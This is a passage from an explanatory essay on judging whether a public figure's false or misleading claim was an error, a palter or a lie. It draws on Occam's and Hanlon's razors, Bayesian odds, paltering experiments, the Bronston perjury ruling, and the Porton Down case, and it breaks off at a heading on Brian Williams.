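# Inferring intent from a powerful person's public claims: Occam's razor and its limits

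## What has to be explained when a public claim turns out wrong

When a president, a chief executive or a government department says something false or misleading, other people have to work out why. They can eventually check the statement against the facts, but they cannot observe the state of mind behind it, so they infer it from what the speaker (the public figure or organisation that made the claim) knew, had said before and stood to gain. This is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Arguments about it use two general tools. Occam's razor, or the principle of parsimony, is the principle of preferring the explanation that assumes less, other things being equal. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

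People care why a claim was wrong because they judge the same act differently depending on the intention behind it. Scientific American's *But I didn't mean it* describes an experiment in which Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. In one version he did it on purpose, to make them work harder for future profits, and in the other he made a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both, but people blame the first executive more, and they tend to see intended harm as greater.

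### Seven explanations of one sentence

Suppose a transport minister tells parliament that a new railway signalling programme "is on schedule". It is nine months behind the timetable her department announced. The case is invented and tidier than real ones, but it has room for all the usual explanations:

1. Honest error. The minister believed the programme was on time, had decent grounds for believing it, and was wrong. Perhaps the contractor had hidden the delay from everyone.
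2. Bad information from staff. Her officials told her it was on time and she repeated it. She is honest on this account, but somebody below her may not be.
3. Carelessness. An accurate report was sitting in her papers and she did not read it, or read it too fast.
4. Motivated belief, meaning a sincere belief that a person holds partly because it suits them. She saw the worrying figures and talked herself into thinking the contractor would make up the time.
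5. Indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. She wanted to get through the question and had no real view about the dates.
6. Misleading by true words, or paltering. The department had quietly replaced the old timetable the month before, the programme was keeping to the new one, and she knew what her listeners would take her to mean.
7. A lie: a statement the speaker believes to be false, made (on most definitions) to deceive. She knew about the delay and said the opposite so that parliament would not find out.

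The list runs roughly from least blame to most, though it is not a single scale. Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, sort the causes of error into epistemic defects, such as missing information, lapses of attention and being deceived, and moral defects, such as self-interest, pride and prejudice. The first three explanations fit fairly cleanly under epistemic defects, and lying under moral ones. Motivated belief is hard to classify this way because self-interest produces a sincere mistake. Explanations can also combine. Officials might soften a report because they know the minister dislikes bad news, and she might then fail to ask the obvious question because she would rather not hear the answer.

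The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four guilty states of mind, which a reader who had practised criminal law listed in a 2017 comment on Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*. A person acts with purpose when the harm is the goal, and with knowledge when they are aware that harm is almost certain but don't aim at it. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious risk, and negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. On this scheme, a minister who left the report unread looks negligent, and one who suspected a problem and spoke anyway looks reckless. The scheme is useful here mainly because it helps people consider more than whether she "meant it".

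### Three separate questions

People who disagree about the minister are often arguing about different questions. One is whether her statement was false. Another is whether it misled anyone, meaning it left them with a false belief, even if the words were true or the effect was unintended. A third is what she believed and what she was trying to do.

These questions can have different answers. If the department had reset the timetable, the sentence was true but still misled people. If every member of parliament had already read a leaked report of the delay, the sentence was false but misled nobody. And if she thought the programme was late and said "on schedule" to hide it, but the contractor had caught up without telling her, the sentence was true but she still lied, at least on the definition above.

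Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Project records can settle the first, and the second requires knowing what the audience understood. Only the third, which is the hardest, requires an inference about a mind. Proof that the sentence was false helps little with that inference. It rules out paltering, which requires true statements, but the other six explanations remain possible.

### Belief, intention and motive

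The question about the speaker's mind itself has three parts. Her belief is what she thought was true when she spoke. Her intention is what she was trying to achieve by speaking, such as convincing parliament that the programme was fine. Her motive is why she wanted that outcome, perhaps because an election was six weeks away or a rival was after her job.

Observers usually find the motive first, because motives tend to be public. But a motive alone is weak evidence of a lie. Nearly every minister has a reason to say that programmes are on time, including the ministers whose programmes are on time. And a person with a motive to lie can still be mistaken. Ballantyne and Ditto make a version of this point in a note, saying that an opponent may really have the bad character attributed to him even if it did not cause his mistake. So if the minister had a reason to lie and said something false,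 it does not follow that she said it for that reason.

Motives can also lead to motivated belief as readily as to lying. Wanting the programme to be on time could tempt her to deceive parliament or to believe the optimistic forecast. Finding that motive makes both more probable relative to plain honest error, but does little to show which occurred. Evidence about what she believed can distinguish them. A message in which she discusses the delay, dated before the speech, would count for far more than any amount of detail about the election.

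Failing to find a motive for deceit does not show that a minister was sincere either. She might have deceived parliament to protect a colleague or a delicate negotiation without anyone outside her office knowing the reason.

### The wording of Occam's razor

Some people will say the simplest explanation is that she got it wrong, and others will say it is that she lied. Both are appealing to Occam's razor, so it helps to know what the principle permits.

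The famous slogan that entities must not be multiplied beyond necessity appears nowhere in the texts of William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham*. He did write that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", as translated in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William of Ockham* also quotes him as writing "It is useless to do with more what can be done with less". His fullest statement is that "nothing ought to be posited without a reason given", unless it is self-evident or rests on experience or on Scripture.

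All of these rules are about what to assert, and none of them justifies a denial. According to the 2015 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ockham thought that humans can never be sure which things are necessary. He also thought that everything except God exists contingently, so even if the world could exist without a thing, that doesn't prove the thing is absent.

Modern philosophers call the two readings the razor of silence and the razor of denial. Under the razor of silence, if A explains the facts, one should not assert B as well, but B may still be true. Under the razor of denial, one should conclude that B is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* calls them the agnostic and the atheistic razor, and observes that scientists who invoke parsimony mostly want the atheistic one, which needs its own justification. For example,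 if a car stops and the fuel gauge reads empty, the driver has no reason to claim that the car is also out of oil, but she has no reason to claim that the oil is fine either.

Suppose it emerges that the minister's officials gave her a wrong briefing, and that the briefing is enough to explain what she said. A careful reporter who follows the razor of silence does not write that she also knew the truth, while one who follows the razor of denial writes that she did not know it. That claim could be badly wrong, since a minister can receive a false briefing and know better.

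The usual modern form of Occam's razor is a principle for choosing between theories. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, it is rational, other things being equal, to prefer the theory that commits us to fewer kinds of thing. "Prefer" can mean believing the simpler theory or merely adopting it as a working theory. An investigator can start from the explanation that the speaker was wrongly briefed, and request the briefing papers, without believing it. Popular versions tend to leave out both this distinction and "other things being equal". The *FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin* advised in 2006 that "the least complicated explanation of an event is usually the correct one", which is a contestable claim about how often simple explanations are true.

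"Other things being equal" is a demanding condition. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that rival hypotheses rarely explain the same facts equally well, so the razor applies in very few cases. The encyclopedia entry adds that one theory's commitments are seldom a subset of the other's, which is the only case where counting them is easy. Neither explanation of the minister's claim is the other plus an extra assumption. The lie explanation assumes that she knew the claim was wrong and chose to deceive, while the wrong-briefing explanation assumes that an official got it wrong and that she trusted him. I doubt that anyone could tell which assumes less just by counting.

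### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule replaces the count of assumptions with a comparison of probabilities. Its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives for any two rival hypotheses, is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one explanation is relative to another before considering the evidence at hand. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, the relative probability of the two explanations given that evidence.

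Two possible explanations of the minister's claim are that she lied and that her staff misinformed her. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the staff explanation four times as probable, because ministers mostly repeat what officials tell them, so the prior odds of a lie to staff error are 1:4. Then a leak shows that an accurate report of the delay reached the minister's papers a week before she spoke. The observer estimates that such a report would turn up in 80 out of 100 cases where a minister had lied, and in only 10 out of 100 where officials had misinformed her. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, and the posterior odds are 1:4 × 8:1 = 8:4, or 2:1. If these were the only two possibilities, the probability of a lie would have risen from 20% to about 67%.

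Carelessness is a third possible explanation. Suppose the prior odds of staff error, carelessness and a lie are 4:3:1. A careless minister is just as likely as a lying one to have had the report in her papers, so the likelihoods are 10, 80 and 80, or 1:8:8. Multiplying the prior odds by these likelihoods gives 4:24:8, which is 1:6:2. A lie is still twice as probable as staff error, but carelessness is now three times as probable as a lie, and the probability of a lie is two in nine, about 22%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the relative odds among the listed hypotheses are correct however much probability belongs to hypotheses off the list. The absolute probability of a lie does depend on which hypotheses are listed, and leaving out carelessness here would triple it to two in three.

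The rule also shows where two people disagree. A loyal supporter who starts with odds of 1:40 for a lie against staff error and a hostile columnist who starts at 1:1 may both give the leak a likelihood ratio of 8. The supporter then ends at 1:5 and the columnist at 8:1. Their conclusions differ because they had different opinions of the minister before the leak.

### Four views on how to choose

Writers on the subject have defended four broad policies. The first is to presume error, following Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Someone who follows this policy assumes the minister was mistaken unless ignorance and confusion can't explain what she said.

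The second is to infer the aim from what the statements achieve. Hoffman argues for this, as does Zack Davis in *Why didn't you tell him the truth?* (2020), an essay on the reasoning forum LessWrong. If a minister's statements reliably leave parliament with the same convenient false belief, observers can treat creating that belief as the purpose of the statements, whatever she believes her purpose to be.

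The third is to compare all the rival explanations on all the evidence, as in the calculation above, presuming nothing for or against the speaker beyond the prior odds.

The fourth is to judge the pattern and leave motive open. Nate Soares's *enemies vs malefactors* (2023), another LessWrong essay, argues that harmful people often lack explicit malice and that communities should defend themselves against them anyway. A parliament taking this approach could stop relying on the minister's delivery dates after the third wrong one, without first deciding what she knew.

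## How to tell true, misleading and false statements apart

All four views start from a claim that went wrong, and people often disagree about the motive because they never settled what the speaker said. Someone reports that the minister "lied about the railway", and the argument moves on to her character before anybody has looked up the sentence. It helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Find the exact words, and the question they answered.
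2. Check whether the words are literally true.
3. Write down what a reasonable listener would conclude from them.
4. Check whether that conclusion is true.
5. Only then ask what the speaker believed, and what she wanted her listeners to believe.

If the words and the conclusion are both true, there is nothing to explain, and the observer can stop before the last step.

The word "reasonable" matters because some listener will always misunderstand. A listener who took "on schedule" to mean that trains would run next week is responsible for his own mistake, but one who took it to mean that the department was meeting its announced dates made a reasonable inference. Sometimes two conclusions are both reasonable. An observer should then write down both, because picking the more damaging one means deciding the speaker's intent in advance.

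### How true words carry a false message

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words literally mean. He proposed that people in conversation assume the other person is cooperating by giving enough information, saying what they believe and have evidence for, keeping to the point and speaking clearly. When a remark taken literally would fall short of this, the listener looks for a further thought that would make it cooperative. Grice called that thought an implicature.

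In one of Paul Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only where the garage is, but the remark would be pointless if he thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open. If the passer-by knows that it closed an hour ago, his remark is true but misleading.

Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but it may be shut." This gives observers a rough test for separating what someone stated from what he implied. The minister could have said "we are on schedule, though it is a new schedule" without contradicting herself. Her listeners inferred that she meant the old timetable, but she never stated it.

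What a statement implies depends heavily on the question it answers. In January 1998 Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton, in the past tense, whether it was true that he had no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense made his answer true, but many viewers took it as a denial that there had ever been one. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) opens with this exchange as an example of paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

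### Samuel Bronston's Swiss accounts

The best-known legal case on true but misleading answers is *Bronston v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in January 1973. Samuel Bronston's company made films in Europe and at one point held 37 bank accounts in five countries. It sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964, and two years later a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath about the company's assets. Asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, Bronston said no. Asked whether he ever had, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The lawyer then asked whether Bronston had nominees with Swiss accounts, and did not press him about his own.

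Everything Bronston said was true. He had no Swiss account on the day of the hearing, and the company had once held one in Zurich. But he had previously kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, making deposits and writing cheques that came to more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the answer implied there had never been a personal account, and that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably take it that way. In a footnote he gave an explanation very close to Grice's. Competent witnesses do not usually reply with irrelevancies, so a questioner may assume that the remark about the company was meant to deny that the man ever had an account.

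Burger nonetheless held that this was not perjury, because Congress had made it a crime for a witness to state something he believes false, but not to imply it. He thought the lawyer should have noticed that the answer did not fit the question and pressed until it did, which would have taken only one more question. He also worried about juries guessing at intent, since honest witnesses give answers that don't fit too, when they misunderstand a question or, being nervous, read too much into it. He acknowledged that Bronston's answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade".

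Burger's reasoning applies only partly to public claims, because it relies on a questioner who can press for a clear answer. He contrasted perjury with fraud, where the law goes further in punishing people who use true statements to create a false impression, because the speaker chooses and arranges what to say. A speech or a press release is much more like the fraud case. A minister who takes one question and leaves can evade it as freely as a witness could, but no lawyer is there to press her.

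The case also shows why an answer should be judged together with its question. The trial judge gave the jury the example of a man who went into a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times he had gone in, said "five". The judge called that answer technically true. Burger doubted it, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it purports to answer, and "how many times?" asks for the total.

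The Court returned to this area in March 2025. According to Roberts (2025), in *Thompson v. United States*, former Chicago alderman Patrick Thompson took out three loans totalling $219,000 from one bank, then told federal officials that he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a statute against "false" statements. All nine justices agreed that the statute does not cover statements that are misleading but not false, and they sent the case back to the lower court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States*. The ruling leaves open how to classify a given sentence. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, stressed the role of context in deciding when a misleading statement becomes a false one. "I borrowed $110,000" is true as a remark about one loan, but on Burger's reasoning it is hard to call true as an answer to "how much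 do you owe?". Courts have separate tests for the speaker's state of mind, which belong with the third view.

### When a falsehood is a lie

Under the traditional definition, already applied to the minister, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Most philosophers agree that the speaker must believe the statement is false, but they disagree about whether the speaker must also intend to deceive.

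Thomas Carson denies that lying requires an intent to deceive. He imagines a student caught cheating by a dean who is sure of his guilt but never punishes anyone who does not confess. The student knows this, so he says he did not cheat, though he isn't trying to convince the dean. Most people would still say he lied, and Carson concludes that a liar is someone who vouches for the truth of a falsehood, whether or not he expects anyone to believe it. Roy Sorensen calls such cases bald-faced lies. Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that the student is only making a move in a disciplinary procedure, or, with Jennifer Lackey, that he does aim to be deceptive in a wider sense, because he is withholding a confession.

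Spokesmen often repeat denials that no reporter in the room believes. Under the traditional definition of lying, which requires an intent to deceive, they may not be lying. An accuser using that definition must show that the spokesman knew the truth and meant to deceive, while under Carson's definition it is enough to show that he knew the truth.

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars from speakers who don't care about the truth. A liar has to keep track of the facts to steer people away from them, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, which may happen to be true. Frankfurt gives the example of a Fourth of July orator going on about the Founding Fathers, who wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. If Frankfurt is right, a liar's falsehoods should cluster where the truth would hurt him,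 and a bullshitter's errors should be more scattered, including some that do him no good. This pattern is useful to look for, but it can't be seen in a single statement.

*Poisonous Words* (2018), an essay on Cardiff University's blog, describes how a sincere speaker can still be negligent. Its example is "Credulous Trump", an imagined president who sees only low-quality news and believes it. He is neither lying nor bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but he can still be negligent if he has a duty to get the facts right, does not investigate enough for someone with that duty, and does not hedge. The essay applies this to a real tweet in which Donald Trump, then a candidate, wrote that "of course" there was large-scale voter fraud. He may or may not have believed it. But a presidential candidate owes voters some care with facts, even minimal checking would have made the claim look very unlikely,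 and he stated it as self-evident. An observer can establish all of this without knowing what he believed, so a charge of negligence is much easier to support than a charge of lying.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is usually no better morally than lying to them. Many people feel that a careful evasion is less bad, because the listener draws the false conclusion herself and so bears some responsibility for it. In one of Saul's cases, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was happy and healthy, but knows that he has since died. Saul finds it absurd to think the doctor behaves better by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" than by saying "he's fine". Whether it is right to spare her the truth doesn't depend on which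 sentence the doctor uses. Saul allows exceptions for special settings such as courtrooms, where the participants know the rules and someone has the job of asking follow-up questions. She also thinks that preferring misleading to lying can reveal something about a speaker's character, since a person who sincerely believes that lying is worse may be trying to do right.

Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered, or misled people with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies that often. Some 57% said they misled by omission, letting a false belief stand. When they paltered, 32% thought they were being honest, compared with 5% when they lied.

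A second experiment tested whether the preference for paltering over lying held when the palter was less likely to work. The researchers asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start, and offered a $1 bonus if it sold. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. Some participants could choose between the truth, with a 30% chance of a sale, and a lie, with an 80% chance. Others could choose between the truth and a palter about how well the car had started in freezing weather the week before, with a 60% chance. Even so, 71% of those offered the palter took it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie.

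To study how paltering affects its targets, the researchers then had 80 students each sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the research team. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and each student asked what the buyer planned. Some buyers truthfully said they planned commercial building, some lied and said housing, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

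| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who expected commercial use | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived sellers about as well as lying did, and the differences between the two in the table were too small to be statistically significant in a group of 80. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth.

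People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge their own conduct less harshly than their targets do. Rogers and colleagues asked 258 people to imagine a car sale, half as a seller who had paltered about the engine and half as the buyer. On a seven-point scale of ethical conduct, the sellers gave themselves 3.4 and the buyers gave them 2.5. In live online negotiations between 98 pairs, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers they misled rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. In a final experiment, people who imagined paltering in answer to a direct question judged themselves more harshly than people who imagined volunteering the misleading remark.

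These results make one common defence nearly worthless as evidence. A politician who says with conviction that "everything I said was true" may well feel honest, but so do a fair number of people who mislead on purpose. The experiments are less help in spotting a palter. The buyers in the car study rated the seller only after reading that he had knowingly withheld the facts, information the public usually lacks. All the main studies also concern bargaining, and several used imaginary negotiations.

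One author, Francesca Gino, later lost her tenure at Harvard over findings of research misconduct in other papers. She disputes those findings. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where her collaborators report who handled the data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. Todd Rogers has posted that survey's data online.

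Other researchers have tested how ordinary speakers distinguish lying from misleading. Weissman and Terkourafi (2019), in *Are False Implicatures Lies?*, tested many kinds of implicature and found that, with some exceptions, people judged the false ones misleading but did not call them lies. Reins and Wiegmann (2021), in *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?*, found people more willing to say that someone can lie without stating a falsehood, especially when he seemed committed to what he had implied. So two people who agree about every fact of a case, including the speaker's intention, may still disagree about whether the speaker lied.

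### Do news outlets lie?

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the distinction to journalism in December 2022. He argued that the media often deceives people but very rarely makes up facts, and that this is as true of Infowars, the conspiracy site run by Alex Jones, as of the *New York Times*. He went through readers' counterexamples in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*.

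A report can mislead even when the facts it cites are accurate. Infowars ran an article about the 2012 school shooting in Connecticut under the headline "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook". An FBI crime report did list no murders in the town that year, because its figures came from local police and the state police had handled the shooting. Another site claimed that vaccines had killed more people than COVID, citing a poll in which 7.9% of respondents reported a vaccine death in the household and 3.5% a COVID death. Alexander thinks the respondents must have misunderstood the question, since their answers would imply several million deaths that no morgue had noticed, but the site reported the poll accurately. The *New York Times* also accurately reported an Iraqi defector's claim to have worked on secret weapons facilities. Later reporting suggested that the defector was lying.

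Some of his critics insisted that they had seen plain lies, for instance about voting fraud. Another pointed out that Infowars had gone bankrupt after a $965 million defamation verdict over its claim that the shooting was a hoax, so its current pages might be unusually careful. Alexander answered that the older articles follow the same pattern. *On Bounded Distrust*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander, concedes that officials and journalists once kept to unwritten rules against stating outright falsehoods, but doubts that they still do. Hanania, however, goes further than Alexander in *Why the Media is Honest and Good* and defends the American press as an honest institution.

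Alexander seems right that many notorious stories rest on a true fact, but his test is generous. Read literally, the Infowars headline about Sandy Hook comes close to a false statement about the FBI, which published a table with a zero in it but did not say that nobody died. He also concedes that another Infowars article contained a false history of the Illuminati, but excuses it because Infowars had not invented the story, which does not make it true. He did not sample articles systematically either. For several claims, he searched Google and took the first suitable result.

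The bigger problem is Alexander's inference that most people behind such stories are trying to reason under uncertainty and failing. An honest crank and a cynical editor would both publish true facts in a misleading arrangement, the crank because those facts impressed him and the editor because they are safe to print. Finding no invented facts therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one, and does little to show which of them published the story. His narrower conclusion holds up better. Banning false sentences is not enough to remove misleading stories, because someone still has to judge which true facts matter.

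### True reasons that are not the speaker's own

Someone can also mislead people about his motives while saying nothing false about the subject. In December 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House staffer, gave an interview to Robert Wiblin (introduced in Wiblin 2025, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*). Ball said he had entered the field to defend open-source AI, meaning systems that anyone can download and run, because he feared that a few companies would otherwise gain too much power. His public writing had said more about innovation and spreading the technology. He still thought those arguments were true, but he had chosen them to suit what he called the "locally optimal discursive environment". He agreed with Wiblin's gloss that this meant saying things that make sense to people.

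On the five steps, Ball's words pass the check for literal truth. They did not mislead someone who only wanted to know whether open-source AI helps innovation, but they did mislead a reader who took the articles as a guide to what a well-informed person was worried about. An essay that gives reasons normally implies that those reasons moved its writer, though people disagree about how strong that implication is. Readers know that lawyers and campaigners choose arguments to suit their audience, but they tend to assume that an independent commentator is giving his own view. A sentence admitting the other motive would have removed the problem. Nobody could have found that motive by checking the articles for errors, and it came out because Ball volunteered it.

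A later dispute over OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that he had no equity in the company centres on a similar gap between what he said and what listeners understood.

### Boris Johnson on Porton Down

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain blamed Russia. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, defended that conclusion on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle by citing scientists at Porton Down, the government's military research laboratory. The laboratory's chief executive later said its scientists could identify the substance but not where it came from.

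Cardiff University's essay treats this as a fairly clear lie. It reports Johnson as saying that the scientists were "absolutely categorical" that the agent was made in Russia, but the words "made in Russia" are not in his answer. According to DW, the interviewer, Zhanna Nemtsova, asked both how Britain had found out so quickly that Russia was the source and whether it had samples. Johnson said that the people from Porton Down "were absolutely categorical", and that when he asked one of them "are you sure?", the man said "there's no doubt". In the Gulf Times version, but not in DW's, Nemtsova interrupts just before the word "categorical" to put it to Johnson that the scientists have the samples, and he says "They do."

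When Johnson said the scientists were categorical, he could have been answering either the question about Russia or the one about the samples. If he was answering the one about Russia, he said something false. That is the natural reading, especially as he went straight on to say that Britain had little alternative but to act as it had. If he was answering the one about the samples, he may have meant that the laboratory was sure the substance was Novichok, which was true but misled nearly everyone who heard him.

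His state of mind is even harder to determine. He may have known that the scientists could not name the source and said otherwise, which would be a lie. He may have been so sure of Russia's guilt that he mistook the scientist's certainty about the chemical for certainty about the culprit. Critics might fairly call that arrogance, though he would have been sincere. Or he may have wanted to sound authoritative and not cared exactly what the scientist had confirmed, which is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

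The Cardiff essay chooses the explanation that Johnson lied, on the grounds that he had a confirmed history of lying. That record is a good reason to raise the prior odds of a lie, but it also raises the odds of bullshit, since a man who has often been careless with the truth may have been careless again. The essay itself warns against this kind of confidence, calling accusations of lying implicitly arrogant because the accuser assumes he knows better than the speaker what the speaker believed.

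It would help to have a note of what Porton Down told Johnson, and to know what he was asking about when he said "are you sure?". Without these, the firmest verdict comes from applying the essay's test of negligence. A foreign secretary who accuses another state of attempted murder has a heavy duty to get the evidence right. By his own account, Johnson had spoken to the scientist. He could have asked him whether the laboratory knew the source, and he answered without hedging.

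## The first view: presume error before malice

An observer who followed Hanlon's razor would have resisted the Cardiff essay's verdict on Boris Johnson, at least until ruling out an honest mistake. The rule in its present form began as an entry in a joke book. Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, was a computer programmer at an army depot, according to Rowan Simpson's *Hanlon's Razor*. He submitted the maxim when the publishers of a collection of jokes about Murphy's law asked the public for more. Stafford-Fraser's *The origins of Hanlon’s Razor* places it on page 52 of *Murphy's Law Book Two* (1980). A friend recalled in a 2001 email that Hanlon's prize was ten copies of the book.

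The idea is much older than the name "Hanlon's razor". The narrator of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) writes that misunderstanding and neglect cause more of the world's trouble than malice does. In Robert Heinlein's 1941 story "Logic of Empire", one character tells another that he has blamed villainy for what stupidity caused, a mistake Heinlein called the "devil theory". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, quotes Heinlein's line and suggests that programmers like the razor because they work every day with systems built by well-meaning but short-sighted people.

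Unlike Goethe's line, which describes the world, Hanlon's is a rule for judging other people, so it needs a justification. Its defenders have argued that it makes judgements more accurate and that it makes people treat each other better.

### What the rule requires

Ballantyne and Ditto propose a sharper version of the rule, which applies only when either malice or stupidity could plausibly explain someone's error. In those cases, an observer should never blame a moral defect if an epistemic one explains the error adequately. Nobody needs the rule to explain a wrong answer in arithmetic, or to judge a man who sees nothing wrong with torturing innocent people for fun. Despite the word "never", enough evidence can overturn the presumption.

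On this view, "malice" includes pride and self-interest, so the rule protects a speaker from more than the charge of lying. If the transport minister believed the contractor's forecast because it suited her, that is partly a moral defect. Under the rule, an observer should prefer the explanation that her officials misinformed her, provided it is adequate.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "adequately". A wrong briefing could have produced almost any false statement a minister makes. If an explanation is adequate whenever it could have produced the error, an observer can hardly ever conclude that anyone lied. If an adequate explanation has to be probable, given everything known about the case, the observer must compare it with rival explanations, and the rule becomes a version of the third view with a bias towards innocence. Ballantyne and Ditto say that whether stupidity is an adequate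 explanation "deserves careful scrutiny" each time, but they don't set a standard.

### The case for accuracy

The accuracy argument starts from the claim that observers moralise too much. Ballantyne and Ditto cite experiments in which people expected others to act on the worst motive available. Observers with that habit will often mistake error for malice, and a rule of presuming error first should correct for this.

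An observer can go wrong by blaming malice for an honest mistake, or by excusing malice as a mistake. The razor reduces the first error at the price of more of the second. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common honest mistakes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer without the razor wrongly blames 30% of honest mistakes and misses 20% of deceptions. With it he wrongly blames only 10% of the mistakes but misses half of the deceptions. Over 100 false claims, his errors come out like this:

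| Mix of claims | Razor used? | Mistakes wrongly blamed | Deceptions missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mistakes, 20 deceptions | No | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| 80 mistakes, 20 deceptions | Yes | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 mistakes, 50 deceptions | No | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 50 mistakes, 50 deceptions | Yes | 5 | 25 | 30 |

On these figures, the razor improves accuracy when honest mistakes make up more than 60% of cases and reduces it when they make up less.

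The evidence that observers moralise too much is mixed. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) asked 481 Americans how many liberals and conservatives fitted descriptions such as "illogical" or "have bad intentions", on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Opponents scored 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality. The pattern held for both sides and was replicated in a representative sample. In an earlier Pew survey, by contrast, 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American and 36% called them more unintelligent. If Hartman and colleagues are right, many partisans already think of stupidity first, so the razor has less to correct than its defenders suppose. However, participants still rated opponents as much more immoral than their own side (3.67 against 2.46), and the study did not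 test whether the ratings were accurate.

Hoffman doubts that quick suspicion is a fault at all, because he thinks people would hardly have evolved to see bad intent so readily if it were rare. A commenter on his essay replied that thinking and saying bad things about competitors is useful in itself, so people might have evolved to do it whether or not the accusations were true. Neither of them gave data.

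### The case for charity

Even an inaccurate presumption of error might be worth keeping if it helped people get along. Two parties who think they want the same thing but disagree about the means have much more to discuss than two who each think the other wants a bad outcome. Someone who thinks an opponent is misinformed may also bother to show him evidence, and may learn something in the process.

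Ballantyne and Ditto illustrate this with a story Joe Biden told at Yale in 2015. As a young senator in the 1970s, Biden was disgusted with Jesse Helms for arguing against a bill for disabled people, and told the majority leader, Mike Mansfield. Mansfield replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after seeing a newspaper advertisement in which he asked for a family. He advised Biden to question another man's judgement but never his motives, because "you simply don't know his motives". That is stricter than Hanlon's razor, which allows a charge of malice once the innocent explanations fail. The story also supports the presumption less than it seems to, since Biden changed his mind after learning a fact about Helms.

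Nate Soares, whose later essay belongs with the fourth view, made a version of the charity argument in *Assuming Positive Intent*, a 2017 post on his blog Minding Our Way. He called the ability to expect good intentions by default "an extremely valuable public good". Everyone in a community benefits when its members can disagree without suspecting each other, and each accusation of bad faith, even a false one, reduces that trust. Soares accepted that communities sometimes face people who do mean harm, and that exposing them can be worth the damage. But he thought accusations of bad intent were usually wrong, and he recommended first asking the other person to describe the world in which their actions would be justified.

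Soares distinguished losing trust in someone's judgement, which leaves room for argument, from losing trust in whether they are pursuing the common good, after which discussion often breaks down permanently. He was not asking anyone to go easy on bad decisions. He also limited his claim about good intentions to "small high-trust communities", which a government and its voters are not. Voters can't informally ask a minister what she was thinking, and politics selects for people who want power. So his argument gives little reason to think that ministers mean well, though his distinction between judgement and intent still applies to them.

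### Brian Williams's helicopter

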